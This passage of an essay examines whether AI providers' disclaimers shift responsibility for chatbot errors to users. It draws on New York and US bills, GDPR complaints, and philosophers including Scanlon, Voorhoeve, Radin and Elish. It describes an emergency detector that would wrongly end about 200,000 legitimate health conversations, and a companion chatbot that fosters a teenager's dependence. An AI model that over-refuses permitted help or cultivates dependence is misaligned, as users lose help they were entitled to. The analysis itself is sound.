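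Bills in New York would go further. Senate Bill 5668 would make a business that uses a chatbot liable if the chatbot's materially misleading or incorrect information caused a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Senate Bill 7263 targets chatbots that give advice only a licensed professional may give. Under both, a company could not disclaim liability merely by telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot.

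That wording lets a company argue that the ban covers only notices like "this is a chatbot", not warnings like "this answer may be wrong". A court might read it more broadly, given the bills' purpose, but a drafter who wanted the ban to cover error warnings could have mentioned them. Neither bill appears to have become law, although the one on professional advice attracted a good deal of attention in early 2026. New York's legislative session ends with the year, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

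Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, settling a question that Conway had to work out by analogy, and let people sue in federal court over defective design and missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit a company's liability. Because "unreasonably" is open to interpretation, some caps on liability for financial losses might survive. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

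### Accuracy under the GDPR

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. The duty was not designed for chatbots, and it protects the person the data describes even if that person has never used the service.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI based on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 it complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it falsely told him that he had murdered two of his children, and included true details such as his home town. Joakim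 Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may all be untrue.

noyb's argument fits the wording of the law well, since Article 5 contains no exception for data that comes with a warning. The authorities have partly endorsed it. A task force of European data protection regulators reported in May 2024 that warnings about ChatGPT's reliability help people to avoid misreading its output but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The same report objected to companies transferring the risks of their business to the people whose data they process. These were preliminary views and bind nobody, and neither of noyb's complaints appears to have led to a published decision on accuracy.

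There is also a reasonable argument that a disclaimer contributes to compliance, because how accurate data has to be depends on its purpose. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has applied this principle to generative AI. A model that helps people write fiction does not need accurate output about real people, and clear communication about what a system is for can affect how accurate it must be. This argument is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which people use to look up facts and which OpenAI sells partly for that purpose.

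The law may also demand a level of accuracy that engineers can't yet deliver. OpenAI can block a name or filter an output, but it can't open and edit a person's record inside the model the way a bank can update a customer's address. If the accuracy duty required perfect answers about everybody, no general chatbot could operate in Europe. Regulators are more likely to ask for reasonable steps, such as acting quickly once somebody complains.

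### The case against duties that nobody can waive

When a duty can't be waived, customers can't choose to accept more risk in exchange for a lower price, because the price has to cover compensation for everyone. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that this is often a bad bargain for widely sold products. They reasoned that reputation and regulation already push companies towards safety, and estimated that lawyers and administration cost about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

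Vaccines are the most worrying precedent. In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine, many of them based on weak scientific evidence. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar to more than $10 by 1986, and several companies stopped making the vaccine. Congress responded by creating a public fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. Companies kept making vaccines, and families mostly had to go to the fund before they could sue.

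In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman fears something similar for AI. He thinks rulings like Conway's could let plaintiffs' lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also thinks early wins may give them false hope. Companies of OpenAI's size are unlikely to be driven out of business, but small developers and free versions of large companies' products are much more exposed.

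Over-caution is the more realistic danger. For example, Winters wants a court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. Suppose the company builds a detector for this and runs it on 10 million health conversations, of which 10,000 involve a real emergency. If the detector catches 90% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will correctly end 9,000 conversations and wrongly end 199,800. About 96% of the people it cuts off would not have an emergency, and some of them would have no doctor to ask instead.

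A court could avoid this by asking for a milder design, such as putting emergency advice at the top of the answer while the conversation continues. The 199,800 people would then each lose a few seconds. The Restatement's test allows for this because it requires the alternative design to be reasonable, and a design that makes the product useless to most people isn't reasonable. But a jury sees one badly injured person and none of the people the product helped, so a company that fears juries may well choose the blunter design anyway.

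The objection about price is weaker for serious physical injuries than for financial losses. A frightened patient on a free plan has little idea how likely a dangerous answer is, so the option to accept the risk benefits them less than it seems to. OpenAI can measure how often its models miss an emergency.

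## When a warning moves moral responsibility

Companies can win lawsuits over AI errors for reasons that have little to do with who behaved badly. Even after such a win, the injured user can ask whether the company wronged them, and the company can answer that it gave a warning.

Philosophers and legal theorists have examined the answer "you were warned" for decades, mostly without AI in mind. The most useful account is in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's lecture notes, *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019), which separate several senses of "responsible". Two of them matter here. A blame-justifying claim is that someone deserves criticism, while an obligation-limiting claim is that other people don't owe that person any more protection or help. "You were warned" is usually an obligation-limiting claim, so a company can make it without thinking that the user was foolish.

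### The town that moved its hazardous waste

Scanlon's main example, in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is a town that has to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer because it will otherwise eventually seep into the water supply. He had described the same example in more detail in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988. Officials fence off both sites, wet the material down and move it in covered trucks. They use everything from newspapers to sound trucks to tell people to stay indoors. Some chemicals still escape and damage the lungs of a few residents who are unusually sensitive to them.

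In the lectures, Scanlon compares four people who breathed in the chemicals. One man never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk. A woman heard them, became curious and climbed the fence to watch. Another woman thought carefully about the danger, her age and her health, and decided that an outdoor project mattered more to her. A second man heard the warnings and forgot them, so he was exercising in his yard when the trucks went by.

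According to what Scanlon calls the Forfeiture View, the curious woman can't complain because she knowingly passed up the chance to stay safe. The notice argument depends on much the same idea when it treats relying on an answer as the user's choice. Scanlon thinks the Forfeiture View gives too much importance to the decision itself. The forgetful man never decided to take a risk, but if the town did enough to warn and protect him, he has no better complaint than the curious woman. This is because both had a choice under good conditions, whether or not they consciously made one.

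Scanlon explains this by considering why people want choices. Diners like to order their own food because they usually know what they will enjoy. Nobody wants the opportunity to breathe toxic chemicals, so in the waste case a choice is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, as a fence does. People also don't want officials supervising everything they do, or the expense of supervising everyone else. A fair chance to avoid a danger is therefore often all the protection they can reasonably ask for.

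A person who has been warned can lose the right to complain about a harm without having agreed to it. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, gives the example of a gym that is closing down. It notifies members that it will give anything left in the lockers to charity after 1 April. A member means to collect his shoes and racquet, forgets, and loses them. He never chose to give them up, but the owner did nothing wrong.

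Some AI providers are in the gym owner's position, but not all. His notice gave the date and the consequence, the member could easily act on it, and the loss was small. Scanlon stresses that a choice is worth less under worse conditions. For example, if he can't read a menu because it is in Chinese, he may do better to let someone else order. A patient told to "check important info" in an answer about a blood test is in a similar position, because the patient is free to check the answer but has little ability to do so.

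The town also took precautions besides the warning. If the officials had left the trucks uncovered and put up more signs, residents would have had the same choice but much less protection. Scanlon accepts that a warning can weaken a person's grounds for objecting, but he thinks we must still ask whether the warning was enough. For an AI provider, that means looking at how it designed and tested the system as well as the wording of its disclaimer.

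### Precautions that warnings can't replace

The curious woman is a problem for Scanlon because the warning only aroused her curiosity, so she would have been safer without it. If a choice is valuable only as protection, the town seems to have given her nothing of value. Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to want warnings, because warnings usually keep them safe, and that moral principles can't take account of every person's temperament.

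Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), replies that officials can often predict how a population will respond to a warning even if they can't predict what any particular person will do. Governments do this when they put pictures on cigarette packets because pictures work better than words. Voorhoeve imagines that the town can choose among three policies and knows how each would affect two people, Curious and Walker:

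| Policy | Walker | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a standard warning reaches every resident | Stays in, healthy | Goes to look, severe lasting lung damage |
| Vivid Warning: a more persuasive warning reaches fewer people | Never hears it, severe lasting damage | Stays in, healthy |
| Low Emissions: a cover reduces the danger, but the warning reaches fewer people | Never hears it, coughs for a week | Stays in, healthy |

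Most people would probably prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because Curious could have avoided the damage and Walker could not. The Forfeiture View explains that preference, but it also favours Inform Everyone over Low Emissions, since Curious would have no complaint about her ruined lungs and Walker would have one about his cough. Voorhoeve reasonably thinks this is the wrong choice. On Voorhoeve's view, a person's options are worth less if that person is likely to choose a dangerous one, so the town owes people information and some protection from their own bad choices.

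The choice between Inform Everyone and Low Emissions resembles one that AI providers face. A company with a fixed safety budget can spend it on a more noticeable warning or on reducing errors about, say, drug interactions. If few people act on the warning, reducing the errors will protect more people. A provider that can measure both effects has little excuse for choosing the warning because it is cheaper or because its lawyers prefer it.

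Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, goes further than Voorhoeve. Scanlon had compared a warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people, when nobody can know beforehand which 5% it will fail. Everyone who receives it gets some protection, including the people it fails. Stemplowska replies that a warning is often more like a vaccine that doctors already know won't work for a particular group. Most of us know somebody who will text while driving whatever anyone says. She argues that warning such a person is like telling a two-year-old that a biscuit is poisoned and then leaving it in the cupboard.

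The comparison with a two-year-old is too strong for most adults, who can change their behaviour when they have a good reason. Stemplowska also assumes that outside causes determine everything people do, which not everyone will accept. But her objection is a good one when a company knows its warning fails with an identifiable group, such as first-time users with urgent medical questions, and keeps relying on it for them.

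Scanlon allows that the town may have done enough for the man who never heard the warnings, since reaching every resident would have cost too much. But the town can't defend itself by pointing to his choice, because he didn't have one. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief is in a worse position, because a warning wouldn't help them even if it reached them.

### What clicking "Agree" shows

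Companies also point to their terms of use, which users accepted. In *Boilerplate* (2013), Radin, an American law professor, argues that mass-market terms often don't deserve to count as agreements. She starts with a sale in which Sally buys John's bicycle for $120. Sally prefers the bicycle and John the money, so both are better off, and both know what they have agreed to. Radin calls this World A, for agreement. In World B, for boilerplate, people receive standard forms they don't read, wouldn't understand and can't change. She once offered to correct a clause that excused an exercise studio from liability for any injury, and the person who handed her the form refused to discuss it.

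In *Of Priors and Disconnects*, Radin argues that when courts enforce a contract, the state is coercing someone. This is usually justified on the grounds that both sides voluntarily agreed to an exchange that benefited them. She argues that this justification fails in much of World B, and that so far nobody has found a better one. She doesn't think every standard form is invalid, because real contracts fall along a continuum and many are close enough to the ideal of voluntary exchange. But she considers some clauses clearly too far from it, including those that bind people who don't know about them and those that leave people with no practical way to get redress.

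Radin adds that companies know better than anyone that people don't read these terms. A chatbot provider therefore can't honestly treat a click on "Agree" as evidence that a user knew about its liability cap. The warning under the text box is harder for her to criticise, because it is short, plain and visible.

Ben-Shahar's *Regulation Through Boilerplate* (2014) defends fine print. He points out that Sally and John don't know the terms of their deal either. If a wheel falls off, the law supplies rules about warranties and damages that neither of them could recite, and a form that limits the buyer to a refund may be easier to understand. He thinks asking for informed consent instead is hopeless, since even patients mostly don't read or use medical consent forms. Like the defenders of liability caps, he argues that harsh terms keep prices down, and compares them to the non-refundable air tickets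 that many people happily buy.

The argument about price is a good reason not to ban every harsh clause, and Radin's objection to it is only partly convincing. She argues that a legal remedy worth almost nothing to each customer in advance may still be worth a lot to a society whose members need to trust the businesses they deal with. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much more everyone should pay for the remedy. Radin (2014), in *What Boilerplate Said*, also complains that Ben-Shahar mistook a strong idea of autonomy for the focus of her book.

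Ben-Shahar's defence is much less useful to a company that says its users chose the risk. He argues that the terms may be a good deal even though people don't know them, and he doubts that disclosure can make people well informed about complicated decisions. If he is right, an AI provider can say that its terms keep subscriptions cheap, but not that they made users aware of the danger. He thinks people choose well by relying on cues such as ratings, reputation and their own experience. These cues can mislead people who use a chatbot, because a user who has had a hundred good answers about cooking has learned little about how well it handles tax questions.

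Scanlon's view of consent falls between Radin's and the companies'. He thinks people can be bound by terms they didn't read if they should reasonably have understood what they were accepting. He jokes about clicking "Agree" to a software update and finding that he has assigned half his income to Bill Gates, a clause nobody should reasonably expect. A user of a free chatbot should probably expect that the company won't cover a large financial loss, but they have no reason to expect that they are agreeing to pay the company's legal bills, as some providers' terms require.

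### The human who absorbs the blame

Companies that warn users to check an AI's output give them a job but may not give them the means to do it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies what happens to people in such jobs when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had limited control over the system.

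One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the managers had known for weeks about problems with the filters whose blockage started the accident.

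Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control back, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall they should have known how to correct. Airbus had begun replacing those sensors on similar aircraft, but not yet on this one. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so after that only the pilot can officially fail.

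An AI disclaimer can have the same effect. If the provider has said that the system makes mistakes, a wrong answer counts as the system working as described, so the product can't be at fault and the only remaining failure is that the user didn't check.

The comparison has limits. The pilots had about four minutes, while most chatbot users can take a day to think before they act, and nobody forces them to act at all. Elish also writes mainly about how the public and the press assign blame, so her cases don't prove that the operators deserved none, and the pilots did make a basic error. By contrast, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients huge overdoses, the press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. A lay patient reading a wrong answer about symptoms often can't see the error either, but may still be blamed because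 of the warning on the screen.

### The argument from induced reliance

Scanlon's town wanted everyone to stay away from the waste, and it gained nothing when the curious woman climbed the fence. AI providers want people to use the answers, which makes their warnings harder to take at face value. The objection to a provider's reliance on its warning can be set out like this:

1. The provider profits when people rely on its answers without checking most of them.
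2. It designs and markets the product for that kind of use.
3. It knows, or could easily find out, that a generic warning mostly won't change how people use it.
4. A company that encourages a kind of behaviour and profits from it can't excuse itself merely by pointing to advice that it expects people to ignore.

Therefore, the provider can't point to the warning alone to show that relying on the answer was the user's own choice.

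The first premise follows from how these products save time. Suppose a briefing note takes an hour to research and write. An assistant drafts it in 5 minutes, and checking every claim takes another 45. Checking everything cuts the time saved from 55 minutes to 10, so most of the benefit depends on not checking. This is less true of a cover letter, which the user can check by reading it. Providers also lose customers who are embarrassed by errors, so they profit most from reliance that turns out well. The premise is an inference from how people use these products and doesn't depend on company accounts, but it applies more to factual questions than to other uses.

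The evidence for the second premise varies by product. Google has promoted its AI Overviews as able to "take the work out of searching", and the Munich court thought they would be much less useful if people had to check every link. But providers also link to sources, and Microsoft advises its designers on how to reduce overreliance. A search summary is of little use to someone who reads every source anyway, whereas a car is still useful to someone who obeys the speed limit. This weakens a provider's possible argument that it promotes use, not blind trust, just as a car maker promotes driving, not speeding.

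The third premise is true of the warnings now in use, though it is weaker for small developers. ChatGPT's own disclaimer made no significant difference in two randomised trials, although a disclaimer that gave a reason for checking helped on one task in a third trial. A large provider can run such tests on its own product in a week, but a hobbyist who releases a free model can't. Still, anyone who relies on a warning as their main precaution has good reason to find out whether it works.

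The last premise is a moral claim. Suppose a bar sells a challenge to drink ten shots in ten minutes and prints "drink responsibly" on the menu. The customers are adults and share the blame for what happens to them, but the owner can't claim they drank against the bar's advice. The owner can't sincerely mean both the advice and the challenge, and makes money from the challenge.

AI providers can fairly object that comparing them to the bar makes them look worse than they are. A drinking challenge does nobody much good, whereas most answers from a good assistant are right and many people benefit from them. That benefit is a strong reason to offer the product, just as the safety of the water supply was a strong reason to move the waste. It also limits the precautions that users can demand, since a check that made every answer take ten minutes would burden them more than it helped. But it doesn't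 show that the provider did enough for the few who are harmed. The town couldn't have justified leaving the trucks uncovered on the grounds that most residents would benefit from the move.

A second objection is that adults have the right to take risks. Scanlon's woman with the outdoor project is the best example because her decision wasn't foolish. She knew the danger and how it applied to someone of her age and health, and she decided the project was worth it. A user could make the same kind of decision about a chatbot if the provider said, for example, that its assistant gets one in five questions about immigration forms wrong. "Can make mistakes" gives no such figure. The objection is therefore a reason to give users better information, and a provider that does so has a much better claim that they chose the risk.

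The argument is much weaker when checking is easy. If a user asks a general assistant when a museum closes, and the museum's website is one click away, they are in roughly the same position as the gym member. The provider may have encouraged the reliance, but the user could easily have checked the answer. The argument is strongest for questions that people ask because they have no other affordable source.

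Providers also can't foresee every use, which excuses them for failing to prepare for strange ones. Stemplowska points out that people who were neither warned nor protected may still have no complaint if protection would have cost too much, as in a war-torn country that can't afford a fence. But providers don't need to predict individual questions to know that people will ask about health, law and money, which their own terms mention, just as the officials in Voorhoeve's example didn't need to know who Curious was.

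### Four users

A structural engineer asks an assistant what load a beam can carry. The assistant gives a figure, warns that it used an old edition of the building code, and names the table to check in the new one. The engineer has the new edition but uses the old figure anyway. The warning identified the error and the remedy, and the engineer was trained to act on both. Neither Scanlon nor Voorhoeve would blame the provider much, even if it profits from busy engineers. The people who will stand under the beam never had a choice, but they were depending on the engineer.

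**The patient.** A man feels a new tightness in his chest on a Friday night and asks an AI assistant whether it can wait until Monday. The assistant says it sounds muscular and tells him to rest. The usual warning about mistakes appears under the text box. He isn't blameless, because he could have seen a doctor and most people know that chest pain can be serious. But he asked because he couldn't judge the symptom himself, and the answer gave him a reason not to see a doctor, which was the one check that would have worked. The provider could foresee the question and could have tested the answer, so it keeps most of the responsibility for the bad advice. If the assistant had told him to call an ambulance and he had gone to bed, his share of the responsibility would be much closer to the engineer's.

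A 14-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for hours every night and stops seeing friends. A notice in the chat says that the character isn't real. Scanlon's example also involves 14-year-olds. He argues that it would be reasonable to reject a rule that held them to long-term contracts they made without adult guidance, because they are so likely to choose badly, even though many choose well. Voorhoeve thinks that a defender of the Forfeiture View could reach the same result by saying that 14-year-olds lack the self-control and experience that give a choice its moral weight.

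So on both views, the notice shifts little or no responsibility to the teenager. It also doesn't address the danger, which, as in the *Garcia* suit, is dependence. Parents who knew about the habit and ignored it may share the blame, but the company can't assume that parents know. If the company earns more the longer its users stay, the first premise of the induced-reliance argument fits this case best.

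Suppose someone planning a party asks an assistant for a quick guess at how much ice to buy for 40 people, buys that amount, and half of it melts. The user chose speed over accuracy, knew what a guess was and had little to lose. This comes close to real consent, and the provider would have done nothing wrong even without a disclaimer. But if a tired parent asks for a quick guess at a dose of medicine for a baby, the assistant shouldn't treat the word "guess" as permission to be careless. Scanlon thinks the force of a waiver depends partly on how much the person stands to lose, and the baby, who has the most to lose here, didn't ask for a guess.

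### Why blame doesn't add up to 100%

A user's carelessness doesn't necessarily reduce the provider's blame. Juries can divide damages into percentages because somebody has to bear each dollar of a loss, and two people can't both bear all of it, but blame doesn't have to be divided that way.

If two lifeguards both leave the beach to buy ice cream, and a swimmer drowns whom either could have saved, each is as much to blame as a lone lifeguard who did the same. If there were a fixed amount of blame to share, a third lifeguard who left would make the first two less guilty, which is absurd. On the same assumption, a provider would become less blameworthy for the same careless design as its users became more careless, and it could reduce its blame by advertising to people who don't check its answers.

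It is better to judge each party by what it knew, what it could have done and what it owed to others. At Three Mile Island, the operators shouldn't have shut off the pumps, and the managers shouldn't have ignored the filters. Neither failure makes the other less serious. The engineer's provider acted responsibly because it gave a useful warning, and that would be equally true if the engineer had followed it.

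A user's carelessness can still affect what the provider owes that user. If the user had a good chance to avoid the loss, the provider may not owe compensation, even if it was careless in ways that put other people at risk. This is the difference between Scanlon's two senses of "responsible". Stemplowska also stresses that someone with no complaint about an injury may still have a claim to help. Even on Scanlon's view, the curious woman may be entitled to treatment for her lungs.

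The same reasoning applies to careless users. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a chatbot's false accusation can't pass all the blame to the company that made the chatbot.

A provider still has duties after a mistake. Suppose it learns that its assistant has been giving the wrong deadline for a tax appeal. Even if the first user should have checked, other people may have received the same answer and not yet missed the deadline, and only the provider can find the error and correct it for all of them.
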